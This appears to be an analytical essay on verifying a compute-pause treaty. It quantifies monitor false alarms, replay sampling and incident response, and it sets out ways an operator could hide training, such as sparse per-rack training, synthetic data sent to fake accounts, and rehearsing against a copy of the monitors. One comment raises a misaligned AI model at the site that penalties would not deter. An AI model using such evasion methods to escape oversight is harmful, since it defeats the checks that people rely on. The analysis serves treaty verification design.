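
Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on one chip. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 alarms an hour, or 273,000 a day. If each took ten minutes to check, about 1,900 inspectors would need to be on duty at all times.

Even this figure is uncertain, because the alarm came from an idle chip and the test included very little serving. If 7,000 chips raise alarms at the idle rate and the other 93,000 each raise between zero and 6.3 an hour, the total is between about 800 and nearly 600,000 alarms an hour.

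A better detector would help, but probably not enough by itself. For the site to have at most one false alarm a week, each chip would have to average 1,900 years between them. Confirming that rate would require testing the detector on millions of chip-hours of work known to be honest.

Inspectors therefore have to combine alarms. Serious training keeps many chips busy for hours, whereas false alarms should be scattered if they are independent. Assume that each false alarm lasts 30 seconds. The average number of chips in alarm at any moment in a rack of 72 is then λ = 0.068, and the number of times a day that chance alone would put k chips in the same rack into alarm together is about

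273,000 × λ^(k−1) × e^(−λ) / (k−1)!

| Chips in one rack in alarm together | How often chance would cause this somewhere on the site |
|---|---|
| 2 | 17,000 times a day |
| 3 | 590 times a day |
| 4 | 13 times a day |
| 5 | Once every four days |
| 6 | Once every ten or eleven months |

An operator could respond by training on only a few chips in each rack. Inspectors would then look at how much time each chip spends in alarm per day. A chip that did no training would average about 80 seconds. Among all 100,000 chips, one would reach seven and a half minutes by chance only about once in 50 days. A chip that trained for an hour would far exceed that.

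Real false alarms won't be fully independent. Kimpson's monitor flagged 0.1% of idle time on one day and 9% on the next. If whatever changed affected a whole hall, dozens of compliant racks would cross the threshold together. Inspectors would have to set their thresholds using weeks of observation at the site as well as the formula.

Alarms can also be combined over time. Kimpson and colleagues did this with their simulated site meter. For each five-minute window, they calculated p, roughly the share of training-free windows that look at least as much like training. They turned it into a score,

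e = 1 / (2√p)

and multiplied the scores together, raising an alarm when the product passed 1,000. An ordinary window with p = 0.5 scores 0.7 and lowers the product. A window with p = 0.01 scores 5, so five of them in a row would trigger an alarm. Only three of 2,000 simulated days without the large training run produced a false alarm. Treating each window separately, with a 1% false-alarm rate, would have produced about three a day.

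### What the inspectors examine

Even when alarms are combined, they are best used to choose which records to replay. Each day, the inspectors draw 3,000 records at random from the whole site and another 1,000 from the racks with the most suspicious readings. They include the site-wide draw because an operator that had learned to fool the probes might otherwise never face a replay. If all 3,000 pass, inspectors can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of the site's records are false.

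The system overview distinguishes three ways a check can go wrong. If the operator can't produce a record that matches its hash, the operator fails the check. If the record matches but the re-run gives a different output, the operator may have lied about the work, or the equipment may be faulty. If the checking machines disagree with one another, they release no result, and the disagreement prompts an investigation. Both sides agree on a maximum rate of such faults, because the inspectors could build a machine that leaks a secret one bit at a time through deliberate failures.

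If one honest record in 10,000 fails the check, the inspectors expect 0.3 failures a day among the 3,000 random records. Four or more failures in a day would occur by chance about once in ten years, so four is a reasonable trigger for an investigation. An operator could still falsify about 0.05% of its records, the output of about 45 chips, with only a 10% chance of reaching the trigger on any given day.

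A monthly tally closes most of this gap. In 90,000 checks, an honest operator would average nine failures and the cheating one would average about 52. If a second trigger were set at 20 failures a month, an operator that accepted a 10% monthly risk of reaching it could hide the output of only about six chips.

A commenter on the overview objects that a cheater could stay within the usual noise instead of evading the checks, and rely on inspectors becoming used to false alarms and dismissing anomalies. Monthly tallies largely solve this problem for replay, provided honest failures are rare and steady. They work much less well for software that classifies outputs by purpose. If such software wrongly flagged 1% of honest records, it would produce 900 false flags a month. If the rate were actually 1.2%, there would be another 180, and an error that small in the estimated rate could conceal the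 output of about 190 chips.

### Four uses for the same 28 racks

Suppose the operator sets aside 28 racks, which hold 2,016 chips, and logs all their work as serving customers. The table shows the result each check should give if the log is true and the result it should give if the racks are doing something else.

| Check | Ordinary serving | Conventional training | Rollouts from changing weights | Synthetic data from the approved model |
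|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current probes | Quiet | Alarm | Probably quiet | Quiet |
| Site power meter | Quiet | Unreliable at this size | Quiet | Quiet |
| Traffic cap | No effect | Slows training across racks | Slows delivery of new weights | No effect |
| Replay | Passes | No genuine records to replay | Fails | Passes |
| Adding up chip-hours | Adds up | Gap too small to stand out | Adds up | Adds up |
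| Records of later use | Show ordinary customers | May show the finished model | May show the training run | Can show text kept or sold for training |

The probes should expose conventional training quickly. At any moment, about 95 chips across the site would be showing false alarms, and training would add alarms on about 2,000 more. The operator would also have to fake records of customer work for these chips, and copies of old answers would show up as duplicates. The site-wide checks are much weaker. The racks hold 2% of the chips, less than the 6% auditing error that Dean and Larsen hope to achieve, and Kimpson and colleagues didn't test their meter on training that made up less than 20% of the load.

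A probe can't distinguish rollouts from serving, but about 65 of the 3,000 records sampled at random each day would come from these racks. Once the weights had changed enough, most of those 65 should fail an exact replay, far above the trigger of four failures. At the chip speeds assumed earlier, an operator training on a sixteenth of the tokens would also need about 96 undeclared chips to calculate the weight updates.

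Synthetic data from the approved model passes every check on the chips, cables and outputs. In a year, the 28 racks would generate about 32 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as DeepSeek-V3 was trained on. All 127 terabytes of text would fit on a few large hard drives.

Auditors can detect this violation only from records of what happens to the text afterwards. There are no declared training runs during the pause, so they can't work back from a training set and have to start with the accounts that received the text. If the operator invented customers for these racks, the fake accounts use about 2% of the serving compute. A sample of 30 accounts, weighted by compute, would have a 48% chance of including at least one fake account. Six monthly samples would raise that chance to 98%.

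The auditor would still have to recognise the account as fake. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing inspectors alongside staff, whom they could question about their work. An engineer might be able to explain in a minute why an account with no contract receives 90 billion tokens a day.

### An alarm at two in the morning

At 2:10 one night, alarms go off on six chips in one rack. Within a minute they have spread to 28 racks. The log shows a bulk job in which the approved model reads millions of documents for a customer. This explanation is plausible, since Kimpson and colleagues warn that large inference batches can have a rhythm like training's, but claiming such a job would also be a good way to hide training.

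*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) describes the core aim of nuclear safeguards as timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities of material. A compute treaty would need its own definitions of "timely" and "significant". At 40% of peak speed, these racks could reach the MIRI draft's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in about 35 hours, so the parties in this example have agreed that the inspectors must decide within 30 hours.

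| Time since the alarm | What the operator must provide | What the inspectors look for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Job logs, and one rack frozen with its memory intact | A declared job that could explain the signal |
| 6 hours | 1,000 records from the affected racks | Records that fail replay |
| 18 hours | The same job, run again under observation | The same power pattern and running time |
| 30 hours | Software, the frozen memory and staff for interview | A cause that both sides can reproduce |

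All 1,000 records pass. This shows that the model read the documents, but the chips might also have done other work. The re-runs suggest that the job accounts for 94% of the racks' time. The remaining 6% would be enough to keep 121 chips training.

The operator therefore wipes the other 27 racks and repeats part of the job while the inspectors watch. That part takes as long as it did before, and the probes record the same pattern. The operator might have deliberately slowed the repeat, so the inspectors also run some of the work on a borrowed machine that they control. The time also matches there, which suggests that the missing 6% was overhead. The inspectors find no hidden program in the frozen memory.

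The inspectors report that they found an undeclared type of work but no evidence of training. The operator corrects its declaration, and the inspectors record the new job over several days. To avoid the silent failure in Kimpson's experiment, they have to add these recordings to both the model of normal work and the data that sets the alarm threshold. They then run disguised training again to check that the monitor still detects it.

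If the repeat had finished 15% sooner than the original, capacity equal to about 300 chips would have been unaccounted for. Repeated replay failures confined to these racks would also have pointed to hidden work, since a general software fault should appear on other racks too. If the operator had refused to repeat the job, or had lost the records after the inspectors chose them, the inspectors could have reported a breach of procedure without proving that any training took place.

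The two governments might still disagree about the cause. Panda points out that in arms control, unlike in IAEA safeguards, the parties themselves judge whether the other side's behaviour fits the agreement. An escalation procedure therefore needs an outcome that doesn't depend on their agreement. Here, if the alarm remains unexplained after 30 hours, the operator must switch the racks off and keep them off while the investigation continues. This limits the damage from a real violation, and an honest operator loses 2% of its capacity in the meantime.

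Limiting the immediate response also gives governments time to avoid a serious mistake. The system overview warns against escalating over ambiguous evidence, citing the overconfident assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Panda likewise advises against building verification around the worst case. Daley would have the parties agree in advance what counts as a significant breach and what consequences follow.

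### When the risk of being caught deters cheating

The system overview relies on a condition that it credits to the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. Cheating doesn't pay if

chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain

Suppose that cheating would bring the operator's government a gain worth $1 billion, and that being caught would cost it the $5 billion site. A chance of detection above 20% should be enough to deter cheating. Replay would easily exceed that for the rollouts. The monthly account check would exceed it for synthetic data only if auditors recognised the fake customers.

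Detection costs the operator money only if someone imposes a penalty. If the operator expects other states to act on one finding in ten, the expected cost is at most $0.5 billion, even when detection is certain, and cheating is profitable. Governments might hesitate because the evidence is secret, they depend on the violator for trade, or they are cheating too. Panda writes that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, and better probes wouldn't change that.

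The operator may also know better than the inspectors how likely it is to be caught. It can build a private copy of the monitoring system, practise against it and attempt only the methods that reliably evade it. Public tests of detectors could therefore overstate how well the detectors would deter a determined state.

Another commenter on the overview objects that the design treats only human groups as possible cheaters. A misaligned AI model running at the site might not care what happens after people catch it. The checks might still expose what it did, but penalties aimed at its operator wouldn't necessarily deter it.

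The condition is hardest to meet when a violation could bring a decisive advantage. If the gain were worth $100 billion, losing a $5 billion site would not deter anyone, however good the inspectors were. A large enough lead might even let the violator escape punishment, so the expected penalty would shrink as the gain grew. Switching off suspicious racks within 30 hours helps because it can stop a violation before it produces much, but it doesn't affect undeclared chips. Daley adds that a state expecting a durable lead would have little incentive to accept monitoring.
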